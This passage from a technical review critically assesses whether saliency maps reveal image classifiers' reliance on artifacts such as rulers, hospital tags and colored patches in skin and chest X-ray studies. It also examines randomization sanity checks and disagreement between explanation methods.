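The control models ignored the tag, but their maps matched the ideal tag map nearly as well as those of the models that relied on it. The K-SSD scores therefore look encouraging, especially for guided backpropagation, only when read without the controls. K-SSD exceeded FAM-GT by at most 0.21, for integrated gradients on hands. For plain gradients on dogs, FAM-GT was higher, so the maps were slightly closer to the ideal tag map when the model ignored the tag. A reviewer with one map and no control could hardly tell whether a network relied on the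 tag.

For every method except guided backpropagation, CCM lies between 0.32 and 0.42, which the team classes as weak similarity. The maps of untagged images therefore differed between the two kinds of network, although the team concludes that such maps give no sign of the problem. Two control models trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, and the tables give no figure for such a pair. Even if the tag did cause the difference, a reviewer could not learn that from an untagged image.

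The team also tried TCAV, the concept method. It raised fewer false alarms, but it detected reliance on the tag only when someone thought to test for tags. ACE, a related method, proposes concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. This might help find unsuspected artifacts, but in the team's trial the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.

### What 200 people made of the maps

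Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model, and 52 were unfamiliar with the field. The team warned some participants, but not others, that networks can rely on artifacts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the most influential training images, or only the network's predictions. The table shows the median ratings.

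| Explanation | Control model, no warning | Control model, warning | Relies on artifact, no warning | Relies on artifact, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected the defective network. The team concludes that none of the explanations worked for people without a warning.

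The maps may have helped a little more than that. People with SmoothGrad rated the defective network one point below the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated it the same or higher. Still, a median rating of 3 is not enough reason to withdraw a medical product. More surprisingly, the warning did not change the median ratings of people with maps. Knowing that some artifact might matter is apparently not enough, and reviewers may need to know which one to look for.

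### A trained reader in place of a person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favorable result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the human reader with a network. The network predicts from a map whether the classifier behind it relies on an artifact. The score is the share of correct predictions on maps from unseen classifiers, so 0.5 is chance.

The theory behind the score concerns how much the two groups of maps differ. If the reader is good enough, its average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, approaches

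$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{JS}\big(P_{\text{relies}}, P_{\text{control}}\big)$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two groups of maps have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. In practice the reader was seldom accurate enough for this to hold, so the team reported accuracy instead.

They used two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes. The artifact was a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each artifact, they trained 100 classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the reader on the maps from 70 classifiers of each kind and tested it on the maps from the other 30. The table gives its accuracy with integrated gradients. The unmarked images in the third column lack the artifact and belong to classes that never had it in training.

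| Collection and artifact | All images | Unmarked images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 59.0% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 61.0% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 98.4% |

In the 3dshapes results, the reader could almost always tell from the map of an unmarked image that the classifier relied on a square found only in other images, although a person sees nothing wrong in such a map. The maps evidently contain more information than people can see.

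But this does not quite show that maps can reveal an unsuspected artifact, because the reader was trained on the maps of 70 classifiers that relied on exactly the same artifact. Anyone who could assemble such a collection for rulers would already suspect rulers. A closer test would be to train the reader on classifiers that rely on squares and test it on ones that rely on stripes. The two groups of classifiers were also trained on different images, one set with the artifact and one without, so the reader may have detected a general effect of the training data, such as stronger or weaker gradients overall, which would not help identify an artifact.

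Cardozo and colleagues also give a good reason to doubt the similarity scores in the X-ray study. Heat maps of random noise got a K-SSD of 0.965 in their test, close to the 1.000 of a perfect map. Their trained reader was right only 51% of the time on the same noise, as expected. Adebayo's team had estimated that two random images have almost no structural similarity, so the two teams probably scaled their maps differently. A measure that depends so much on scaling is a poor basis for comparing methods, although it is safer for comparing networks within one method.

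### Chest X-rays whose diagnosis flips

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to recognize an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images and to none of the negative ones.

Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the share of the artifact's pixels that fall among the highest-scoring 10% of pixels in the map. A second measure compares the maps of an image with and without the artifact, which should differ if the diagnosis does. For both measures, they used at most 100 images, all with a diagnosis that flipped when the artifact was added or removed.

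Of the five methods applied to a ResNet50, a version of SHAP did best. It located the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly, probably because SHAP scores blocks of pixels and one block can cover a small tag. Attri-Net gave the most balanced results across the three artifacts. It is itself a classifier that draws a map for each disease and calculates the diagnosis from that map, so it can't explain an existing network. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation did poorly.

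Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behavior. Their design supports this conclusion when the goal is to confirm a suspected artifact. They knew where the artifact was, chose images in which it had determined the diagnosis, and did not penalize a method for highlighting other areas. A reviewer checking a new classifier for an unknown artifact would not know which images' diagnoses depended on it.

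Their evidence on false alarms is weaker than it looks. Guided backpropagation marked the artifact about equally whether or not the training data had contained it, which they treat as a failure. They expected a sensitivity of 0 from classifiers trained without the artifact, but even a random map would score about 0.1, because it would put a tenth of the artifact's pixels in the hottest tenth of the map. They also selected only test images whose diagnosis flipped when the artifact appeared. The classifier reacted to the artifact on those images, as Nauta's retrained skin classifier did to patches it had never seen, so a faithful map should mark it.

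The three studies disagree less about the maps than about what the reader of a map may know.

| Study | Reader of the map | What the reader has in advance | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | Similarity scores and 200 people | The exact artifact, a general warning or nothing | Maps mark visible artifacts, with many false alarms; people rarely reject the network |
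| Cardozo and colleagues | A trained network | Labeled maps from 140 classifiers | Maps contain traces of reliance that people don't see |
| Sun and colleagues | Overlap with a mask | The artifact's location and the images it affects | Some methods can confirm a suspected artifact |

### Searching for shortcuts in skin photographs

*Agreement Between Saliency Maps and Human-Labeled Regions of Interest* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) makes the best case that saliency maps can reveal unsuspected artifacts in skin images. Researchers can use its method without having to guess the artifact in advance. People outline the part of each photograph that should matter, and the researchers look for photographs in which the map highlights something else.

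The classifier was an Inception-v4 network that used ordinary camera photographs and 45 items of patient information to sort cases into 26 skin conditions and "other". Its first choice was right 66% of the time. Singh and colleagues took 1,309 random cases from its test set. Three people outlined the relevant region in each photograph, and the team kept the area most of them agreed on. They compared this area with integrated gradients maps using the Dice score and a rank correlation. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the agreed area and the thresholded map, divided by the sum of their areas. The rank correlation uses the whole map without a threshold.

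Some maps highlighted normal anatomy, notably hair, nails and lips. The team is right to call these only "candidate spurious associations". Two of the classifier's conditions were forms of hair loss, for which hair is plainly relevant. Lips and nails show which part of the body is in the picture, and a doctor would use that too. The team did not remove the hair or nails to see whether the diagnosis changed, so some of these associations may be false alarms.

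The method can also miss artifacts. Ink drawn across a lesion lies inside the human outline, so heat on the ink would count as agreement. Cases had up to six photographs, and the team gave each case the score of its best one. A photograph with a suspicious map could therefore go unnoticed if the map and outline agreed in another photograph from the same case. A low Dice score may also mean only that the lesion was small or the map was sparse. The approach makes sense for choosing which photographs to inspect and then edit, but it needs the editing step.

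### A ruler in the corner

*CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, September 2026) contains what looks like a clear case of a map finding an artifact. Grad-CAM++ reportedly "consistently highlights" a ruler in the upper-right corner of HAM10000 images, which Attia and Mukherjee attribute to the method's strong response to sharp, high-contrast edges. They also write that doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them, which could lead a classifier to rely on rulers.

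They did not test which explanation was right. Blanking out that corner, 12% of the image, cleaned up their maps but did not change the classifier. They never added a ruler to a photograph or removed one to see whether the melanoma score changed.

They did test the skin around the lesion, replacing it with artificial skin in six tones for 150 lesions. The original classifier changed its diagnosis in 19.8% of the combinations of lesion and tone. After retraining on images with replaced backgrounds, the figure was 5.4%. The new background also covers any ruler, ink or hair outside the lesion, so losing an artifact could explain some of the changes. The spread in melanoma probability across the six tones is better evidence of reliance on skin tone, because all six versions lack the same artifacts. It averaged 0.25 before retraining and 0.12 after. The classifier probably did use skin tone, but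 this comparison can't show whether it used rulers.

The heat on the ruler can't settle the matter either. Suppose one feature map in the network responds to irregular edges and raises the melanoma score, because melanomas often have ragged borders. A ruler's tick marks activate it too. If nothing else in the network responds to the ruler, the ruler still raises the score. The feature map is then responding to edges, and the classifier is also relying on the ruler, even though it never learned that rulers go with melanoma.

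Suppose a second feature map responds to evenly spaced marks and lowers the score by the same amount, so the ruler has no net effect. Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients when it weights the feature maps, so it would show the same bright ruler in both networks. Removing the ruler would lower the score in the first network and leave it unchanged in the second. Sharp edges can also appear bright when a network doesn't use the object at all, as Clark's team found with their watermark.

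Attia and Mukherjee also flagged an image for "background bias" if more than 40% of the heat lay in its border, which was true of 52% of 3,000 training images. This result depends on how wide the border was. If the border was the outer 20% on every side, similar to the margin they cut away when making lesion masks, it would cover 64% of the image, and the rule would flag even a perfectly uniform map. Such a rule would be of little use for finding classifiers with a real problem.

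### Cues that have no location

A heat map can only show where something is, but some cues a skin classifier might use are spread over the whole photograph, and others are the absence of something.

Color balance is the clearest example. Suppose that a slight pink tint changes a classifier's score by 2.0 in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and that all 50,176 pixels contribute equally, about 0.00004 each. Suppose also that a ruler tick of 60 pixels contributes 0.01 per pixel, or 0.6 in total. When software rescales the map so that its highest value is 1, the tick has a value of 1 and the tint has a value of 0.004 everywhere. The viewer sees a bright tick on a dark background, even though the tint changes the score more than three times as much.

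In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images instead of heat maps to look for such cues in five skin classifiers: two smartphone apps, two academic classifiers, and a model built in the style of a competition winner. An earlier version appeared the same year as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

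For each classifier, the team trained an image generator to make small, realistic changes to a photograph, producing one version that the classifier called benign and another that it called malignant. Comparing the two versions shows what the classifier responds to. The team modified an existing method so that the generator would alter only things that moved the score in the desired direction. Two dermatologists then examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which image was which, and described the differences in their own words.

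The most common difference was how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider, but the background changed too. More prominent skin grooves made two of the classifiers, Scanoma and ModelDerm, more likely to predict "benign". Brown spots, hair and redness in the surrounding skin also affected the classifiers, sometimes in different ways. Pinker skin was especially noticeable in dermoscopic images. The dermatologists noted it in 42% of the pairs for the competition-style model.

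The pink tint usually covered the whole picture, so the team suspected lighting or color balance. To check, they shifted only the color of all 20,260 of their ISIC images. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm, one of the academic classifiers, and higher ones from Scanoma, matching the pattern in the generated pairs. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is good evidence that these classifiers rely on color. The evidence on skin texture is less direct, because nobody had a dependable way to add or remove skin grooves alone.

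DeGrave and colleagues suspect that saliency maps would have missed most of what they found. This is plausible for color, but they did not score maps to test their suspicion. If a classifier uses skin grooves, a map might well highlight the surrounding skin, but the viewer could not tell whether the classifier was responding to texture, tint, hair or brown spots.

A November 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues supports the finding on color. They generated images that differed only in their target color and measured the effect on melanoma classifiers. Darker images scored higher. The score before conversion to a probability moved by 0.84 to 2.49 on average, depending on the classifier, which is substantial given that the normal spread of those scores on real photographs was 2.1 to 3.4.

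Generated images can mislead too. Before Rahman's team corrected their generator, about 80% of the images they tested had colors outside the range that covers 99% of real photographs. An audit using those images would have mixed the classifier's behavior with the generator's errors. Their shuffled-label classifiers gave significant responses, which shows that this kind of audit can raise false alarms. DeGrave's team had no such comparison, which makes their separate color test more valuable.

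Heat maps also scored poorly on blur. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background of one class, K-SSD was only 0.13 to 0.35, against 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. These low scores don't prove that the maps were wrong. The blur covered only the background, but a network could recognize it from the boundary between sharp and blurred areas, or from missing detail in a small part of the background. A faithful map would then match a mask of the whole background poorly. The scores are also uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on hand X-rays with blur, and the team doesn't explain the difference.

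The absence of an artifact is the hardest cue for a saliency map to show. In the ISIC images that Nauta's team used, only benign lesions had colored patches. About 11.5% of all the lesions were malignant, compared with 19.5% of those without a patch. A classifier can therefore treat a missing patch as mild evidence of cancer, but no pixel represents that evidence, so a map can't highlight it.

The formulas lead to the same result. For integrated gradients, a black baseline has no patch either, so the effect of the missing patch is in both the image's score and the baseline's score and cancels out. Relevance propagation may leave that effect in the network's bias terms. Occlusion hides parts of the image but doesn't add a patch, unless the gray box happens to look like one.

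In one of DeGrave's examples, Scanoma wrongly classified a benign lesion as melanoma, partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves. The generated benign version showed this by adding grooves. The same method could in principle add a colored patch, but DeGrave's team caution that it gives limited information about features, such as patches, that rarely appear in the images. Pasting a patch into the photograph and measuring the change in the score is more direct, but someone has to suspect patches first.

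## Do the maps depend on what the network has learned?

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers usually changes its Grad-CAM maps. With guided backpropagation and some relevance propagation rules, the maps may hardly change. A map that stays the same whatever the weights are can't show whether a classifier learned to use ink. But maps can also change for reasons unrelated to how well they explain the classifier, so passing this randomization test is much weaker evidence for a method than failing it is against the method.

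### Random weights and shuffled labels

Before their X-ray study, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomization tests. The weight test works from the output of the network back toward the pixels:

1. Compute the map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
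3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. After each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

The label test trains a second network on the same training images with their labels shuffled. This network can fit the training images only by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the true labels, the maps reveal nothing about the link between images and labels.

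Most later studies measure similarity with SSIM, which compares small patches at the same position in two maps $A$ and $B$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,\text{cov}(A,B)}{c_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ is its variance, and $\text{cov}(A,B)$ is the covariance of the two patches. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no shared structure score about 0.

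Adebayo's team tested a large network for everyday photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing. They reported that plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together. The team can't have used SSIM to judge Grad-CAM, because on the everyday photographs its SSIM stayed about as high as that of the two failing methods.

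For integrated gradients, the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird remained visible in the map. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so features of the photograph appear in the map even when the gradients are meaningless. Someone who displays only absolute values could mistake an untrained network's map for a sensible explanation.

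Untrained networks can also highlight edges. Adebayo's team worked this out for a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter $w$, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $p$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{d \in D} w_d\, a_{p+d}$$

where $D$ holds the nine steps that lead from a pixel to itself and its eight neighbors, and $a$ is 1 wherever the filter's response was positive and 0 elsewhere. On plain skin, the filter responds in the same way at neighboring positions, so the gradient is uniform. Along the edge of a ruler the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the ruler stands out although the weights are random. This may be part of the reason why maps highlighted the watermark in Clark's networks whether or not it had been informative.

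A method that fails the weight test is a poor choice for checking what a classifier learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that a method is suitable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests also measure the whole map, while most artifacts are small. A ruler tick of 60 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, so a method could pass easily and still mark every ruler, whatever the network has learned.

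### Thirty skin networks

Young and colleagues ran a version of the weight test on skin images. Their 30 networks distinguished melanomas from nevi with a mean AUC of 85%. They chose one at random, randomized selected layers from the top down, and recorded how much SSIM fell.

| Method | Top layer | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 23% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Kernel SHAP | 17% | 3% | 5% | 3% | 7% |

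The team concluded that both kinds of map depend on the weights, but they set no cutoff for passing. If the losses are additive, they total only about 36% and 35%, so the maps would have kept almost two thirds of their original similarity.

Another of their checks makes these losses look even smaller. Across three trained networks with the same AUC, the maps' SSIM varied by 20% on average for both methods. A meaningless top layer therefore changed a network's Grad-CAM maps barely more than switching to another working classifier did, and its Kernel SHAP maps slightly less. Part of the Kernel SHAP loss may also come from the method's ordinary variation between runs.

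Young's team took the 20% variation as a sign that equally accurate networks can reach their predictions in completely different ways. That is possible, since the networks also misclassified different images. But a small difference in weights might also shift a map without changing what the network relies on, and the maps alone can't show which explanation is correct.

Their dark-corner example has the same problem. One network correctly classified a photograph of a melanoma with a confidence of 0.999. A second network with the same AUC classified it as a nevus with a confidence of 0.996, and its maps marked the dark corners. No intervention confirmed that the second network was using the corners. The error is also odd because Pewton's team found dark corners more often with melanomas, so a network that had learned that link should have been more likely to predict melanoma. Dark corners may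 have been more common with nevi in this network's training images, or the corners may have had little to do with the mistake.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

The most thorough medical test of this kind comes from radiology. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used 10,675 chest X-rays labeled for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and 14,863 labeled for pneumonia. It tested eight saliency methods on localization, weight randomization, repeatability and reproducibility.

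To measure localization, they treated each pixel of a map as a guess about whether that pixel showed disease. They scored the map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the map covers the diseased region and little else. They compared each method with a network trained specifically to find the disease and with an average mask, which combines the diseased regions of earlier patients and is the same for everyone.

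| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Integrated gradients, noise-averaged, the worst method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to find the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI beat the average mask. However, these scores measure plausibility, so a faithful map could score badly. Arun's team mention that a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax, because doctors treat the condition by inserting one, but much of the tube may lie outside the diseased region. If a classifier relied on the tube, a map that correctly marked it would score lower.

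For the weight test, the team randomized all of an Inception network's weights and compared the resulting maps with the originals. The cutoff was the average SSIM between 50 random pairs of the trained network's maps, so a method passed if randomizing the network changed the map at least as much as switching to a different X-ray did. Repeatability is the SSIM between maps from two separately trained Inception networks, and reproducibility is the SSIM between maps from an Inception and a DenseNet. The last two columns show where each method exceeded 0.5, the team's lower standard.

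| Method | Pneumothorax: SSIM after randomization (cutoff) | Pneumonia: SSIM after randomization (cutoff) | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.250 (0.239), fail | 0.173 (0.200), pass | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 (0.314), fail | 0.253 (0.315), pass | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | 0.306 (0.239), fail | 0.230 (0.212), fail | Neither | Neither |
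| Integrated gradients, noise-averaged | 0.567 (0.501), fail | 0.324 (0.600), pass | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 (0.435), pass | 0.369 (0.542), pass | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | 0.814 (0.631), fail | 0.723 (0.646), fail | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 (0.359), pass | 0.234 (0.299), pass | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 (0.627), pass | 0.494 (0.564), pass | Both | Pneumonia |

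Every method failed at least one test, but several of the randomization results could almost as easily have gone the other way. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM passed by 0.005 (standard deviation 0.106) and plain gradients failed by 0.011 (standard deviation 0.046). Guided backpropagation, the clearest failure in the 2018 study, passed on both datasets, although it dropped below the cutoff only once no trained layers remained.

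The cutoff also favors methods whose maps look alike for every patient. If a method always highlighted the middle of the chest, two different X-rays would produce nearly identical maps, and the cutoff would be close to 1. The noise-averaged version of integrated gradients may have passed the test on pneumonia partly for this reason, since its cutoff there was 0.600.

XRAI localized best and was the most repeatable method, but it failed the weight test on both datasets. On pneumothorax, its maps from a trained network were more similar to those from a random network (0.814) than to those from a second trained network (0.643). XRAI divides the image into regions before scoring them, so much of a map's shape comes from the image. Aksoy also found that XRAI overlapped best with skin lesions. If XRAI behaves the same way on skin images as on chest images, part of that overlap would remain with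 an untrained classifier.

### Why some relevance rules ignore the later layers

Grad-CAM and occlusion maps depend on the output layer because they are computed from its gradient or its score. With some rules, relevance propagation maps do not. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) explain in *When Explanations Lie* why this happens with the positive-weight rule, which drops negative contributions.

Under this rule, each layer redistributes relevance through a table of nonnegative shares, $Z_l^+$. The map is the product of all these tables and the starting relevance $v$:

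$$R^{(0)} = Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, v$$

Suppose a network has two paths, and each layer passes 70% of a path's relevance straight down and 30% across to the other. The melanoma score starts with all its relevance on the left path, and the nevus score starts with all of it on the right. The left-to-right split for melanoma is 70 to 30 after one layer and 58 to 42 after two. After five layers, it is 50.5 to 49.5 for melanoma and 49.5 to 50.5 for nevus, so the two diagnoses have almost the same map.

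With more paths the same thing happens under fairly general conditions. The product of many nonnegative tables approaches a table of rank one, $c\gamma^\top$, and then

$$c\,\gamma^\top v = (\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

The $v$ from the later layers affects only the overall brightness of the pattern $c$, and rescaling the map removes that difference. Negative shares can prevent the convergence because they let contributions cancel.

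Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, using 200 everyday photographs and two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods. The basic rule did not converge, but the alpha-beta rule did at its most common setting ($\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$), although it keeps some negative relevance.

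Using the basic or epsilon rule in the dense layers and alpha-beta in the convolutional layers is a common compromise, but it helps only partly. When Sixt's team tried this with the basic rule on VGG-16, randomizing the dense layers made some areas of the map brighter or dimmer but did not change the details within them. On ResNet-50, the combination did not prevent the convergence across the whole image.

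This could help explain why, in *Reveal to Revise*, the relevance on planted text barely changed even though retraining the dense layers of an EfficientNet made it far less dependent on that text. It can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty method RRR also retrained only the dense layers and sharply reduced the relevance on the text. Those maps therefore did respond to changes in the later layers to some extent.

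### Are the tests themselves flawed?

The main reply is *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022). Binder and some of his coauthors helped develop relevance propagation, so they have a stake in the question, but readers can check their arguments without trusting them.

Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules do badly in the weight test, yet they beat plain gradients and integrated gradients in a test of faithfulness. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tested faithfulness by replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies, one after another, and measuring how fast the network's score fell. The paper traces both results to the way these methods filter out negative values.

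Binder's team argue that SSIM favors noisy maps. If the patch means are fixed and the covariance isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for pure noise. A method that returned random dots would therefore pass with an excellent score. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may explain some of the good results for plain gradients.

They also argue that a network with random upper layers still responds to much of what it responded to before. The lower layers are intact, and strong signals from them tend to dominate whatever comes next. Suppose that one group of cells is at least $K$ times as active as another. The chance that random weights give the weaker group the larger total, when the stronger group's total is positive, is at most

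$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma=\sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{weak}}}{n_{\text{strong}}}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cells in each group. For groups of equal size and $K=10$, this is about 3%. If the weak group has 100 times as many cells, as plain skin around a thin ruler might, it is 25%.

This matters for artifacts because a high-contrast ruler probably causes strong activity in the lower layers. If the layers above them are randomized, erasing the ruler would still change the output, so a faithful map should still mark the ruler. Heat that remains there is therefore not a flaw in the method. Networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, retain even more of the original signal. When Binder's team randomized single layers of a ResNet-34, the network's class scores often stayed strongly correlated with the originals.

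Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the images used in such checks. When a photograph shows a single centered object, that object is the obvious thing to highlight for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks with two objects, for example a photograph of an espresso beside one of a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both pictures for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the check. Most skin photographs also show one centered lesion. A lesion beside a ruler would make a better test if one network had learned to use the lesion and another the ruler.

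Part of the original evidence against guided backpropagation came from a programming error. Sixt's team confirmed that a bug in the 2018 code kept the method's maps identical as the early layers were randomized. However, the method still failed when they ran the test themselves.

These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. Binder and colleagues accept that maps should respond to the weights, and recommend using the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test. The objections don't apply to Sixt's evidence against the positive-weight rule, which came from comparing maps for two classes in an intact, trained network. If the melanoma map and the nevus map are nearly identical, neither can show which diagnosis a colored patch favors.

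### Revised tests and recent medical studies

Hedström et al. proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and developed both further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Smooth MPRT uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise on the result. Efficient MPRT replaces the similarity measure with a check of whether the map becomes more complex after complete randomization. This avoids the problem with SSIM, but it may suit some artifacts better than others. A classifier that relies on dark corners could have a spread-out map before randomization, which leaves less room for complexity to increase.

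Papers from 2026 differ in their use of SSIM. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses it, but only as a complementary check. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops it because of Binder's criticism and instead uses rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions. However, Binder's team had warned that several other measures also reward noise.

Medical studies often run the randomization test on very few images. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* (2026) applied it to Grad-CAM with four X-rays per network. *Signal or noise?* (2026) used heart recordings instead of images. For most methods, the correlation with the original maps fell to almost zero after randomization, but maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation remained partly correlated. Plain gradients were one of the two methods that clearly passed the test in 2018,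 so a method's result doesn't carry over reliably from one kind of data to another.

Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. Two maps that equal 1 everywhere, plus unrelated variations of about 0.2, already have a cosine similarity of 0.96. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested a vision transformer for medical images that has a built-in map. After complete randomization of the weights, that map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, but the overlap between the top 10% of image patches was 0.109, almost exactly chance. The same study found cosines close to 1 for RISE, even though RISE maps necessarily depend on the weights, because the method hides random parts of an image and uses only the network's output.

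Hiding parts of the image also works differently in a transformer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, recommends blocking attention to the hidden patches instead of painting them gray or adding noise, and notes that few medical studies do so yet. Researchers running occlusion tests on a transformer trained on skin images would have to make the same choice.

*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026), a veterinary study of three convolutional networks and three transformers, has the best-calibrated design. It compares the similarity of maps after randomization with two reference values. The upper value is the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 trained output layers, and the lower value is the agreement with the map of a different image of the same class. Young's losses of 23% and 17% would be much easier to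 interpret with similar reference values.

No skin study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Young's test. *CAMEO* screens its maps differently, by adding a little noise to each photograph and using SSIM to check that the map stays the same. Attia and Mukherjee believe this check is what makes the maps safe to use in training. It can catch fragile maps, but an edge detector might pass it easily and mark every ruler without using a network at all.

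## Do the methods agree with one another and with dermatologists?

Saliency methods often produce different maps for the same prediction, and their maps overlap only modestly with the areas that radiologists and dermatologists mark. Neither fact shows whether a map is faithful. Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things, and several methods can agree because they share the same flaw. A dermatologist's approval is not reliable evidence either, because if a classifier relies on ink, a faithful map will highlight the ink and should look wrong to a dermatologist.

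### Six ways to measure disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They considered methods to disagree when the top features, their order or their signs differed. Nearly all thought that raw values from different methods were not comparable.

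Krishna's team turned these answers into six measures. Each compares two explanations of one prediction by one network, which matters because even equally accurate networks can have different maps. If $T_k(A)$ is the set of the $k$ regions with the largest absolute values in map $A$, the simplest measure is

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

Sign agreement counts a shared region only if it has the same sign in both maps. Rank agreement counts it only if it has the same position in both rankings, and signed rank agreement requires both. The last two measures use all $n$ regions. Rank correlation is

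$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of region $i$. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs of regions that both maps put in the same order.

For an invented case, suppose a classifier computes its melanoma score as

$$S = 3\min(1, 2r) + 2l - p$$

where $r$, $l$ and $p$ are the visibility of a ruler, a lesion and a colored patch, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). All three are fully visible in the photograph, so the score is 4.

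| Method | Ruler | Lesion | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local slope, as in a plain gradient map with signs | 0 | +2 | −1 |
| Fall in score when the region is removed, as in an ideal occlusion map | +3 | +2 | −1 |

The gradient and occlusion maps rank the lesion and the ruler differently, but both are correct because they measure the effects of different changes. The gradient map ranks the lesion above the ruler because the ruler's effect is already saturated, so fading it slightly does not change the score. The occlusion map ranks the ruler higher because removing it lowers the score by three points.

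The next table gives the six measures for this case, with $k=2$, beside the values that Krishna's team found for LIME and Kernel SHAP on everyday photographs.

| Measure | Invented case | LIME and Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Sign agreement | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Rank agreement | 0 | 0.85 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.33 | 0.93 |

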